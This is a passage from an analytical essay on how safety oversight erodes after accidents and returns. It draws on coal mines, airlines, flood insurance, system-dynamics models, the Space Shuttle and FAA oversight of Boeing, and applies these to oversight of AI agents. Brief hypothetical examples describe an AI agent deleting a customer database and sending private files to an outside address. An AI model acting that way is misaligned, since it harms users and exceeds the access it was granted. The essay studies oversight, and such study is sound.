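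A later study of underground mines partly contradicts it. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) followed American mines quarter by quarter from 2000 to 2014. After a single death at a mine, less severe accidents there fell by 14 per cent, but severe accidents did not change significantly, even though government inspectors came more often. Disasters, defined as accidents with at least five deaths, had a much larger effect, which extended to other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, those mines had 18 per cent fewer minor accidents and 80 per cent fewer deaths per hour worked. They also produced 11 per cent less coal per hour.

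Inspectors did not visit those other mines more often, so the owners probably acted because they now expected an accident to cost them more. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 per cent. The two studies leave open whether one death makes a mine much safer, but five or more deaths seem to influence even mines that had no accident. Public attention to a disaster was strongest near the mine where it happened, which fits Birkland's view that publicity and severity matter.

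Gowrisankaran and colleagues also estimated that, with a life valued at $6.5 million, the extra safety brought a benefit of $1.93 for each hour worked and cost $4.84 in lost production. On those figures, mines may have put more into safety than was worthwhile, and some of the later relaxation would be reasonable. The result depends heavily on the value given to a life and on the estimated fall in deaths, which is hard to measure precisely because deaths are so rare.

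### Airlines

Airlines with the same number of accidents can learn different amounts from them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) used US airline records from 1983 to 1997 to test whether the variety of causes affects how much airlines learn. It counted both accidents, in which someone died or was seriously hurt or the aircraft was substantially damaged, and incidents, which affected safety or could have done. The nine largest airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, which gave them many events to learn from.

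Investigators identified six causes of a Southwest Airlines accident in 1997. Birds entered an engine, the pilot wrongly abandoned the take-off, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. The airline had also not trained its whole crew together. The only cause of a Delta accident in 1995 was that a flight attendant was out of their seat in severe turbulence, although the pilot had told everyone to sit down.

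Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make it harder to blame the pilot and look no further. They interviewed executives at nine airlines, one of whom described two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the second, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had led both the pilot and the mechanics to rush.

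The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines, which have simpler operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology. But airlines don't always learn from each other. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made them.

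Falling accident rates can also hide erosion in one part of a system. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures showing that Alaska Airlines' accident rate fell from 95.5 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.3 in 1981–86. In 1985, the airline more than doubled the time between greasings of its tail screws.

### Why the lesson fades

An organisation can lose the lesson of an accident when the people who remember it leave. Staff turnover in American mining was 37 per cent a year, and Madsen suggested this as a reason the lesson faded, although the data could not show the cause. If everyone were equally likely to leave, 40 per cent of the staff at the time of an accident would remain after two years, and 10 per cent after five. That is roughly when the mines' extra safety disappeared. The table compares this with the launch industry, assuming constant yearly rates.

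| Years since the event | Knowledge kept from launch failures | Knowledge kept from launch successes | Mine staff still employed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 34% | 63% |
| 2 | 79% | 12% | 40% |
| 5 | 56% | under 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 31% | under 1% | 1% |

Newcomers probably leave more often than experienced miners, so more of the old staff would remain than the table shows. A few long-serving people can keep a lesson alive if others ask them about it. Written rules can also outlast everyone who was there for the accident, but a new employee who doesn't know which accident a rule came from may see it only as a nuisance.

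Polidoro and colleagues list other reasons the lesson fades, including long periods without serious errors, reorganisation, changes in a company's culture, new executives and pressure from investors. A new executive inherits the cost of a safeguard without having lived through the accident that led to it, and cutting that cost is a quick way to show results. The media, lobby groups and government agencies hold companies to account mostly just after a disaster. In 1972 the political scientist Anthony Downs described a similar decline in public concern. People become alarmed by a problem, then gradually lose interest as they learn what solving it would cost.

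It is hard to prove that people are forgetting an accident, because the hazard may have shrunk since then. Flood insurance in the United States avoids most of this problem. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance purchases before and after large floods in thousands of communities. Homeowners decide every year whether to buy a policy, and the federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood. Gallagher also assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant, which is how the government's maps and prices treat it.

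Compared with the year before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person was 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood and 9 per cent higher the year after. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When a community had another flood, the same rise and fall followed. On a graph, this would look much like the sawtooth that Cook and Rasmussen's account of the marginal boundary implies.

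A homeowner using the whole record might estimate the yearly risk by dividing the number of floods by the number of years. In a 50-year record, each flood adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. Nine years later, in a 59-year record, the same flood still adds 1.7 points, so about 85 per cent of its effect should remain. In Gallagher's data almost none did, so homeowners evidently gave recent floods much more weight than earlier ones.

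Gallagher could not establish whether purchases fell because residents forgot or because they moved away. Purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations, which have more newcomers, and stayed close to the raised level in shrinking ones. But counties with many people moving in did not differ significantly from those with few. The same uncertainty applies to companies, where turnover and forgetting would look alike from outside.

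Publicity also had a large effect. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one bought more flood insurance for six years, with an increase about a third as large as in the flooded communities. Local television ran three times as many flood stories in markets that had had a flood. Within a market, the effect on dry communities did not depend on their distance from the flood or on whether the flooded place had a similar flood history. Insurance purchases did not rise more after costlier floods. Apparently, once a flood was serious enough for the President to declare a disaster, further damage changed little.

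The comparison with companies is imperfect, because the buyers here are households and insurance pays for flood damage without preventing it. The rise was also small, from 100 policies to 109 at its peak. But the decline probably left people with too little cover, since Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to flooding have no insurance. Gallagher suggests that policies lasting several years, or renewing automatically, could hold purchases at the level they reach just after a flood. Some caution is needed, because most owners pay 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected losses, and some may overreact at first.

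### Restoring the wrong safeguard

After an accident, an organisation may remove a person and leave the cause in place. Haunschild and Sullivan note that once an airline has fired or transferred the pilot, its managers tend to assume that the problem has gone too. Punishment also makes people less willing to report mistakes, a problem that confidential reporting schemes try to prevent. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (2018), a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, reports that punitive leaders and organisations reduce people's motivation to learn from failure. Madsen recommended that mine investigators spend more effort on what happened and less on whom to punish.

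Other organisations repair only the part that failed. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database, and its developer blocks the command it used. The agent could still destroy the data by overwriting it. A month later the agent sends private files to an outside address, and the developer blocks that address. Each repair is sensible, but the agent still has access to far more than its work requires. An engineer who compared the two incidents might notice this, much as the airline traced its icing accident and its oil leak to the same pressure.

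After a disaster, a country can restore the wrong safeguard. The United States reorganised much of its emergency management after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mainly to deal with terrorism, and then struggled to respond to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Preparing for terrorism had not made it ready for a hurricane, and the focus on terrorism may have drawn effort away from natural disasters.

Sometimes an accident happens even though nothing was wrong with the safeguard. Dahlin and colleagues use the term "spurious failure" for a bad result from a correct process, and "spurious success" for a good result from a faulty one. When both are common, organisations find it harder to learn which practices work. A developer might decide that human review is useless because a careful reviewer once approved a command that did harm through an unknown fault in someone else's software. Or it might send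 reviewers every command the agent issues, including thousands of harmless ones, so that the dangerous ones get less attention than before the accident.

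## Models of the full cycle

Oversight weakens during a quiet period, weaker oversight makes an accident more likely, and the accident brings the oversight back. This loop could repeat for decades, settle or end in collapse. Case histories rarely show which, because few organisations have had more than two or three comparable accidents. A simulation can repeat the loop any number of times, but its results are only as good as its assumptions.

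### A sawtooth from two rules

The small model in this part is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *s* be the level of oversight, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). It starts at 1, loses 10 per cent of its value in each quiet quarter and returns to 1 after an accident. The hazard rate per quarter is 0.2 × exp(−4*s*), which is 20 per cent with no oversight and about 0.4 per cent with full oversight.

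| Quiet quarters so far | Oversight *s* | Chance of an accident in the next quarter | Share of quiet periods already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.9% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 5.0% | 18% |
| 15 | 0.21 | 8.8% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 12.3% | 66% |
| 25 | 0.07 | 15.0% | 83% |

In the first five quarters, oversight falls by 0.41 and the chance of an accident rises by only 1.5 percentage points, so early cuts appear to add little risk. Over the next ten quarters, oversight falls by slightly less, 0.38, but the chance of an accident rises by almost 7 points.

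Multiplying together the chances of getting through each quarter gives the last column. Half of all quiet periods end by about the 17th quarter, and the middle half last between 12 and 23 quarters, or three to six years. About one in ten ends within two years, and another one in ten lasts more than seven. A graph of *s* would be a sawtooth with teeth of very uneven width. In this model, an accident could come three years after one reform and seven years after an identical one, though people would probably think the second reform was better.

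On average, an accident happens every 18 quarters, or four and a half years. If oversight stayed at 1, one would happen about every 68 years.

Halving the speed of erosion lengthens the median quiet period by only about half, because the organisation also spends longer at each of the dangerous levels. If oversight loses 5 per cent a quarter instead of 10, the median quiet period lasts 26 quarters instead of 17.

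### Settling, overshooting and declining

The sawtooth appears because accidents are rare and each one restores oversight at once and in full. Other assumptions give other patterns.

Suppose an AI agent also causes small failures, such as deleting the wrong folder. These are 100 times as common as accidents, and staff respond to each one by closing a tenth of the gap between current and full oversight. With full oversight, there is about one small failure every nine months. Small failures become more frequent as oversight slips, and the responses push oversight back up. If failures always occur at their average rate, oversight falls for about two years and then settles near 0.62. At that level, erosion removes about 0.06 a quarter, and the responses to one or two small failures restore it. The chance of a serious accident is then 1.7 per cent a quarter, or about one every 15 years. This result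 depends on staff treating small failures as warnings, and the near-miss experiments suggest that people often don't.

If each response takes effect two years late, because the developer has to find the money and hire and train reviewers, oversight falls to 0.44 by the 11th quarter, when a serious accident is twice as likely as at the settled level. The responses to the earlier failures then start to take effect. They continue to do so after oversight has recovered, and push it up to 0.75 by the 21st quarter. Small failures have become rare by then, so few new responses are on the way, and oversight drops to about 0.55 by the 33rd quarter. The swings shrink each time, and oversight eventually settles at the same 0.62.

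The last case again assumes rare accidents, but each restoration reaches only 90 per cent of the previous peak. Oversight returns to 0.9 after the first accident and to 0.59 after the fifth. A quiet quarter also reduces oversight by 10 per cent, so every past accident has the same effect as starting one quarter further into the erosion. After five accidents, even the quarter just after a reform has a 1.9 per cent chance of another accident, five times the original figure. Half of the quiet periods now end by the 13th quarter, and after ten accidents half end by the 9th. The fifth accident would come after about 20 years, and anyone who had seen only the first two or three would probably describe a healthy pattern of learning and forgetting, not a decline.

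### Operators and regulators

The few published simulations add detail about why oversight erodes. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* reports that a non-exhaustive search of one research database found seven simulation models of safety. Most use system dynamics, which represents an organisation as stocks (quantities, such as trust, that build up or drain away) connected by feedback loops. Balancing loops counteract a change, while reinforcing loops amplify it.

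Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, modelled a company that operates a hazardous technology and the regulator that oversees it. They argue that a long absence of disasters gives both of them confidence, which leads them to cooperate too much through everyday work. Many accounts of disasters claim instead that the company had captured its regulator. *Supplement S1* documents the model's five balancing loops, 30 equations and 43 parameters.

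In one model, a new technology starts with frequent common failures. Engineers learn from them, the failures become rarer, and everyone perceives less risk. The regulator trusts the company more and agrees to reduce the buffer that stops a dangerous event from becoming a disaster. The company gradually raises productivity at the expense of safety. Industry standards stop changing because there are fewer failures to prompt revisions, and they go out of date as people find new uses for the technology. The likelihood of a dangerous event follows the gap between ideal and actual safety, with a delay. A disaster happens when this likelihood exceeds the remaining buffer, and the size of the excess determines how bad it is. The model is deterministic, so the same settings always produce a disaster in the same month.

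In the 120-month main run, safety slowly erodes until month 52. The gap then becomes too large for insiders to ignore, and whistleblowers speak out. Their warnings have some effect but do not prevent a disaster in about month 63. Perceived risk jumps, the industry reviews its practices, and safety improves sharply. The drive for reform has ended about 30 months later, and safety is slipping again by the end of the run. The run therefore contains one disaster and the start of another erosion, which is not enough to show a repeating cycle.

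Bhardwaj and Akkermans then looked for ways to prevent the disaster. They raised and lowered each of the 12 most influential parameters by 10 per cent, and a disaster still happened in all 24 runs. Larger changes had more effect.

| Change to the model | Result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Normal level of cooperation between regulator and company cut from 0.5 to 0.3 or below | No disaster |
| Insiders speak out at a smaller safety gap (0.56 instead of 0.72) | No disaster, with six rounds of whistleblowing |
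| Lessons from common failures improve industry standards twice as much | No disaster, but the buffer exceeds the likelihood by only 0.02 at the end |
| Initial safety raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | A disaster, but later |

Some of these successful runs may only have postponed a disaster. In the run with six rounds of whistleblowing, the buffer shrank throughout. Another run, with cooperation cut to 0.2 and smaller changes to whistleblowing and standards, had no disaster and a single round of whistleblowing near the end, but cutting cooperation that much prevents a disaster even without the other changes.

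Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the parameter values so that the main run would resemble real disasters, including the Alaska Airlines crash. The run therefore shows that the process they describe can produce such a disaster, but it is not independent evidence that this process caused the real ones. The timing does not match closely. Alaska Airlines began stretching its greasing interval in 1985 and the aircraft crashed in 2000, whereas the simulated company takes about five years to reach disaster.

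Small failures can keep oversight steady if they become more frequent as oversight weakens. In Bhardwaj and Akkermans' model, however, common failures become rarer as engineers learn about them, regardless of what happens to the buffer against disasters, so people feel reassured while the danger grows. The same could happen with AI agents. Each new model may make fewer everyday coding mistakes, and a developer that judges safety by those mistakes would see steady improvement even while relaxing the isolation that limits the damage from a rare, severe failure.

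### What keeps the swings going

Liu and Triantis built a smaller model around the swing between safety and innovation that Haunschild and colleagues found in drug companies. A serious error makes an organisation's attention jump, after which the attention drains away. The amount of attention determines how strongly the organisation focuses on safety. Its safety knowledge, *K*, moves towards that focus, but with a delay, rising when the focus is above it and falling when the focus is below it. The chance of a serious error is

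*P* = γ × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−*p*(*K* − χ))))

Here γ is the highest possible chance, *p* sets how steeply the chance falls as knowledge grows, and χ is the amount of knowledge that halves it.

Liu and Triantis first simulated a single serious error in month 20 of 100, at three levels of severity. Attention spiked immediately, then faded. Knowledge rose more slowly and kept rising after attention had peaked. Worse errors produced more attention and more knowledge. Both eventually fell back to zero because no further errors happened in these runs.

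They then let attention respond to the probability of an error rather than to actual errors. The probability started at 3.5 per cent. Little attention led to little knowledge, which made errors more likely and brought attention back. The organisation swung between learning and forgetting, but the swings shrank until the system settled with knowledge slightly above its starting level. This resembles the example of the frequent small failures. In both cases the organisation responds to a steady signal of the danger itself, which keeps its level of care steady.

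Liu and Triantis say that real swings never die away, because new shocks keep disturbing the organisation. To explore this, they added random variation to the environment and compared a firm focused on safety (χ = 0.2) with one focused on profit (χ = 0.8). The profit-focused firm had more errors and therefore built up more safety knowledge. The difference in errors largely follows from an assumption, since a lower χ gives the safety-focused firm a smaller chance of error at any given level of knowledge. The difference in knowledge is more interesting and fits Marais's point that staff with few incidents to study lose their sense of how a system fails.

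The first insight listed in the paper's abstract is that the time an organisation takes to respond to a serious error strongly influences how it learns in later cycles. This is plausible, and the two-year delay in the illustration above has such an effect. But Liu and Triantis report no runs that vary the delay, so their results don't show how large the effect is. They derived the model from earlier research and have not tested it on data. They suggest testing it with repeated surveys of managers and staff, since attention and knowledge are hard to measure otherwise.

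### The pull of production

In May 1992 an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners, about a year after the mine opened. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) uses the case to examine what happens when accidents also damage production. A local power company had agreed to pay for up to 275,000 tonnes of coal a year whether or not it needed the coal, but it owed nothing for coal the mine failed to deliver.

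In Cooke's model, incidents such as roof falls put parts of the mine out of use, so unfilled orders pile up. Managers then push harder for coal and care less about safety, which leads to more incidents. Balancing loops counter this reinforcing loop, because a high incident rate also alarms managers and miners and makes them more careful. The outcome depends largely on how strongly the pressure for coal weakens managers' commitment to safety. Cooke varied the strength of this effect in a set of runs with heavy losses, in which the normal rate was four incidents a week and each one destroyed 5 per cent of the mine's capacity.

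| Effect of production pressure on commitment to safety | Result |
|---|---|
| Very weak (0.01) | Incidents stay under control and return to the normal rate after about 900 weeks |
| Intermediate (0.3) | Incidents swing between 15 and 50 a week, with a peak about every 150 weeks |
| Strong, as Cooke believes it was at Westray | Incidents grow faster and faster, until in effect the mine blows up |

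Changing one number is therefore enough to make the same mine settle, keep cycling or end in disaster. In the disastrous run, the mine loses two-thirds of its capacity within a year. Managers hire more miners to make up for lost coal, but the newcomers have little experience, and more people are underground when the explosion happens. Something similar happened at Westray, where by late 1991 only 15 of the 70 miners were certified to work in a coal mine.

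Cooke also simulated milder losses, with one incident a week, each cutting capacity by 1 per cent. The mine cleared its backlog within two years, but managers' commitment to safety kept rising and falling for much of the ten-year run. Miners' commitment peaked a year after their managers' did, and incidents reached their lowest point up to 50 weeks after the managers' peak. Managers who judged a new safety policy after six months would probably conclude that it had failed. The effects of any one policy would be even harder to see in a real mine, which faces many disturbances rather than the single one at the start of this run.

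Cooke acknowledges that these swings could mean the model is oversensitive. But as a safety director at a chemical company, Cooke had seen managers launch safety campaigns after serious losses and ease off as things returned to normal.

Cooke checked the model against the public inquiry into the disaster, which found that managers had put coal production before safety. The inquiry supports the loops, but there were no data on the strength of many of them, so Cooke used the same simple type of curve for most. The model also leaves out the geology. More than 650 people had died mining the coal seam before Westray opened, and no amount of commitment might have made the mine safe. The mine also didn't operate long enough to show whether a 150-week cycle is realistic. Its owner went bankrupt, so nobody could restore the safety margin and let it erode again.

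Some AI incidents could create the same reinforcing loop. If a developer suspends an agent for a month after it damages customers' files, the agent's work piles up, and managers may want to bring it back with fewer checks so that it can clear the backlog. When an incident harms outsiders but doesn't disrupt the developer's own work, the loop is much weaker, but the developer also has less reason of its own to restore oversight.

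### How staffing locks in a lower standard

Cooke modelled one mine, whereas Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, simulated a generic organisation over 36 months to compare ways of controlling incidents. In their model, staff complete incoming work, and part of each task is following safety rules. Workers follow the rules more closely when they feel in danger or when managers crack down, and less closely when work piles up. The organisation adjusts its staff numbers over about six months to match how long tasks currently take.

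In the simplest runs, the workload rises permanently by 5 per cent in month 5. If workers' fear for their own safety is the only restraint, they skip some safety tasks to keep up, and incidents stay higher permanently. If managers also crack down whenever incidents exceed an acceptable rate, workers follow the rules again. Tasks then take longer, the organisation hires more people, and incidents return to almost their original level.

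It works badly when the workload varies at random, even though the average stays the same. In busy months, workers skip safety tasks. The organisation then plans its staffing around the shorter time that tasks now take, so it has too few people to do them properly when the workload eases. From about month 20 the incident rate slowly rises. Each crackdown restores some of the lost safety, but pressure stays high and a full recovery becomes almost impossible. A series of small surges doesn't show the need for more staff as clearly as a permanent rise in work does.

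AI developers could lock in a lower standard in this way. Suppose reviewers normally spend a minute on each request from an agent, but a busy quarter forces them down to 20 seconds. If managers base the next budget on that quarter, they will fund a third as many reviewers per request. Going back to a minute would then mean tripling the staff, which is much harder to get approved than keeping the original budget would have been.

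Lyneis and Madnick tested one remedy, planning staffing as though workers always complete every safety task. Incidents fell and stayed steady under the same random workload, but output per worker was much lower because safety tasks take time and produce nothing to sell.

Lyneis and Madnick also let the modelled organisation learn from incidents and improve its rules. When safety had low priority, the better rules reduced incidents at first, but managers then saw less need to crack down, and workers followed the rules less. Even with extremely effective learning, most of the gains had disappeared by the end of the run. Learning helped much more when safety had high priority. That organisation had fewer incidents to learn from, so it learned less in total, but its workers kept to the lessons, and managers never needed to crack down.

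Lyneis and Madnick based the model behind these results on earlier research into workplace safety and did not fit it to any real organisation's records. The direction of the results is more reliable than the timing, since a different speed of hiring or a more variable workload would change when the erosion starts.

Lyneis and Madnick also describe a 2002 simulation by Rudolph and Repenning, in which the number of interruptions waiting for attention contributes more to a disaster than the severity of any one of them. This is another limit on how much small failures can improve safety. They help keep oversight steady while staff have time to deal with each one, but once they arrive faster than staff can handle them, they take up the attention that would have prevented something worse.

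### Moving boundaries and fading floods

Researchers have also turned Rasmussen's picture of an organisation drifting between boundaries into a system dynamics model. In the model, pressure for better performance was enough to push the organisation into operating with a very high risk of catastrophe. The simulations closely matched the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. Those descriptions came from the same literature as the model, so the match tests whether the verbal theory is internally consistent.

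Testing the model on a real organisation would mean measuring the drift. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains why this is difficult for software. Many useful measurements, such as how staff divide their effort, are shares of a whole, so when one share rises, another must fall. Ordinary anomaly-detection methods can therefore mistake a harmless trade-off for growing risk. Software also changes so often that a fixed set of measurements is out of date before a rare accident can test it. A developer that tried to calculate its own *s* would meet both problems. For example, if reviewers spend a smaller share of their day on an agent's commands, they may be neglecting that work, or the developer may have given them an extra task.

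Researchers have also modelled forgetting in the case of floods, which are easier to measure than safety margins. Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues developed models of a town beside a river, in which the town's memory of floods jumps after each one and then decays at a constant rate. If memory fades by 6 per cent a year, for example, half of it is gone in about 11 years. While the memory is strong, people avoid building near the water. As it fades, they move closer, so the next flood does more damage and renews the memory.

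In some versions the town also raises its levees after a flood. Small floods then stop reaching the town, so residents' memory of flooding fades and more people settle behind the levees. When a flood eventually overtops them, it does far more damage than the earlier ones. Restoring the safety margin this way leaves the town with rare severe floods instead of the frequent moderate ones it started with. Something similar could happen if a developer blocks each kind of failure it has seen, then gives its agents wider access because incidents have become rare.

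The early models of this kind used an imaginary town and an invented series of floods. Gallagher's figures on flood insurance are consistent with the idea that memory of floods fades. They don't test the part of the models about levees, because buying insurance does not change where the water goes.

### Races with no second round

Models of competition between AI developers usually leave out the effect of accidents on later safety decisions. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. Adding more teams or letting them know more about each other's progress can raise the danger.

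This model explains why production pressure exists, but it cannot produce a cycle. There is only one race, and the disaster comes at the end, so no team can become more careful after an accident. To produce a cycle, the model would need teams to race repeatedly, survive their accidents and adjust their precautions after each one. It would also have to specify who responds to an accident, since rivals may or may not treat it as a warning to themselves.

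The sawtooth model illustrates how much developers could gain by responding to each other's accidents. If two developers follow its rules and each responds only to its own accidents, each has one about every 18 quarters. If both restore full oversight whenever either has an accident, each has one about every 27 quarters. Madsen found a similar effect in coal mines, where a death at one mine made deaths at others slightly less likely.

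Competition could undo the benefit. If only the developer that had the accident restores its checks, pressure from its rival will push it to relax them sooner than it would alone, which shortens the next quiet period. *Racing to the Precipice* omits these effects, which is right for an irrecoverable accident because there would be no next round.

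## Relapse after reform in spaceflight, aircraft certification and banking

NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and US bank supervisors all have records that continue for years after a major reform, so we can examine what people relaxed in each case, what failed, what they restored and what they then relaxed again.

### The Space Shuttle

In 1982 NASA declared the Space Shuttle "operational", although it was still an experimental vehicle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the agency then tried to launch more often while spare parts ran short and budget shortages reduced the number of safety staff. Meanwhile, hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but engineers judged the first case tolerable and then came to see later cases as normal. In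 January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas eroded the first ring and reached the backup. Around the end of that year, NASA closed the problem in its tracking system. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended a delay because of the cold. They had little data on how cold affected the rings, so they could not prove that a launch was dangerous. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them.

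NASA took 32 months to fly the Shuttle again. It redesigned the joint and moved control of the Shuttle from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters. It also set up a safety office there, as the presidential inquiry had recommended, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the inquiry wanted. A government review in 1990 found that safety offices at the field centres still got most of their money from the projects they were checking. NASA had not changed this by 2003, so it never completed the reform.

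The rest soon began to erode. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the Shuttle's costs by 3 to 5 per cent a year, partly because people thought it had overreacted to the inquiry. The Cold War had ended, Congress and the White House had little interest in a bigger space programme, and from 1994 any overspending on the space station had to come out of the same budget as the Shuttle. The Shuttle budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and the workforce shrank too.

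| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. NASA's safety advisory panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The next year NASA returned control of the programme to Johnson Space Center, reversing a change it had made after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters, objected that ten years under the post-Challenger arrangement had passed without a mishap, and resigned when NASA went ahead. Supporters of the change took the same record as evidence that the Shuttle no longer needed so many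 safeguards.

In October 1996 NASA also handed much of the Shuttle's daily operation, including many safety inspections, to a private company, United Space Alliance. The number of mandatory government inspection points fell by more than half. The safety panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that managers were using past success to justify more risk. Partly because of the close calls, NASA stopped shrinking its workforce in 2000 and began hiring again.

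The reforms after the Challenger accident did not change how NASA treated the insulating foam that kept coming off the Shuttle's fuel tank. After foam struck Atlantis in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given similar earlier cases, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after what became Columbia's last flight.

The accidents alone are consistent with a Shuttle that was always about equally dangerous. Two losses in 113 flights is a rate of 1.8 per cent, and in 1989 a congressional research office had estimated the Shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 per cent. With a constant 2 per cent chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of the 87 safe flights that followed Challenger would have been 17 per cent. The evidence for a cycle comes from the records of staff, inspections and management, to which the Columbia Accident Investigation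 Board had unusually good access. These records show that the organisational reforms came undone while the redesigned joint lasted. Undoing a hardware change would have taken a deliberate engineering decision, whereas staff numbers could fall a little every year.

The investigators did not expect a second round of caution to last either. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that they had no confidence in safe flights for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". The Shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011. With a 2 per cent risk of loss per flight, it had a 64 per cent chance of completing them all without a loss, so those flights are weak evidence of whether the second reform was holding.

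NASA may now be repeating the cycle. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre while carrying two astronauts to the space station. They were unhurt but had to stay there for months. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia, and published a report in which it blamed its own leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). This is an uncommon case of an organisation treating a near miss as a failure, although NASA took well over a year to do so.

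The pressures of the 1990s are also back. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes the safety panel's warning that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that greater use of commercial contracts blurs responsibility for safety. NASA says it is converting some contractor jobs into civil service ones to recover lost skills. If total staff numbers fall at the same time, it will restore one part of its oversight while eroding another.

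### Boeing and the aviation regulator

In the United States, the FAA certifies an airliner's design once, and then every aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA has too few staff to do all this work, so it delegates much of it to employees of the manufacturers. From 2009 Boeing had its own unit for this work and chose the unit's members itself.

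The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing later let the software move the tail about four times as far as it had first described to the FAA, and some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from older disasters, describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on this system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways, and pilots were not told.

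In October 2018 Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Less than four weeks after the President signed it, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. At the end of 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say in who could serve in the Boeing unit that did certification work on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

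The FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates, which each aircraft receives after a final check. This was a visible response, but the final check was never meant to catch design flaws like those behind the crashes. The 2020 law dealt with design more directly, and it required new aircraft designs approved after a December 2022 deadline to have a more modern cockpit warning system. When Boeing could not get its last two MAX models approved in time, Congress waived the deadline in return for smaller improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

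In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the failure was sudden, easy to film and clearly the manufacturer's fault, and the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported most of the later steps shown here.

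| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | Withdrew Boeing's right to issue them for the 787, because of production faults |
| January 2024 | Limited MAX production to 38 a month |
| September 2025 | Began taking weekly turns with Boeing to issue the certificates |
| July 2026 | Returned the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft to Boeing; by that summer the production limit had risen to 47 a month |

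The MAX crashes and the panel blowout form a less clear cycle than the two Shuttle accidents, because the crashes came from a design decision and the blowout from poor factory work. The reforms after the crashes had mostly concerned the design. The FAA had not relaxed its check and was still issuing every MAX certificate when the panel blew out, but that check could not detect missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

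The relaxation since 2025 looks better than NASA's in the 1990s, and is roughly how a regulator that was learning from evidence would relax a check. The FAA and Boeing did the same job side by side for months, and the FAA says their findings were similar when it gave the job back. Its inspectors will still visit the factories, and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said they would now have more time to look for defects early in production, where the missing bolts would have shown up.

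The comparison gives only limited confidence, though. If Boeing's staff certified 200 aircraft during the shared period and missed nothing important, they could still, by the 3/*n* rule, be missing a serious fault in up to 1.5 per cent of aircraft. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and its staff may be less careful once the comparison stops.

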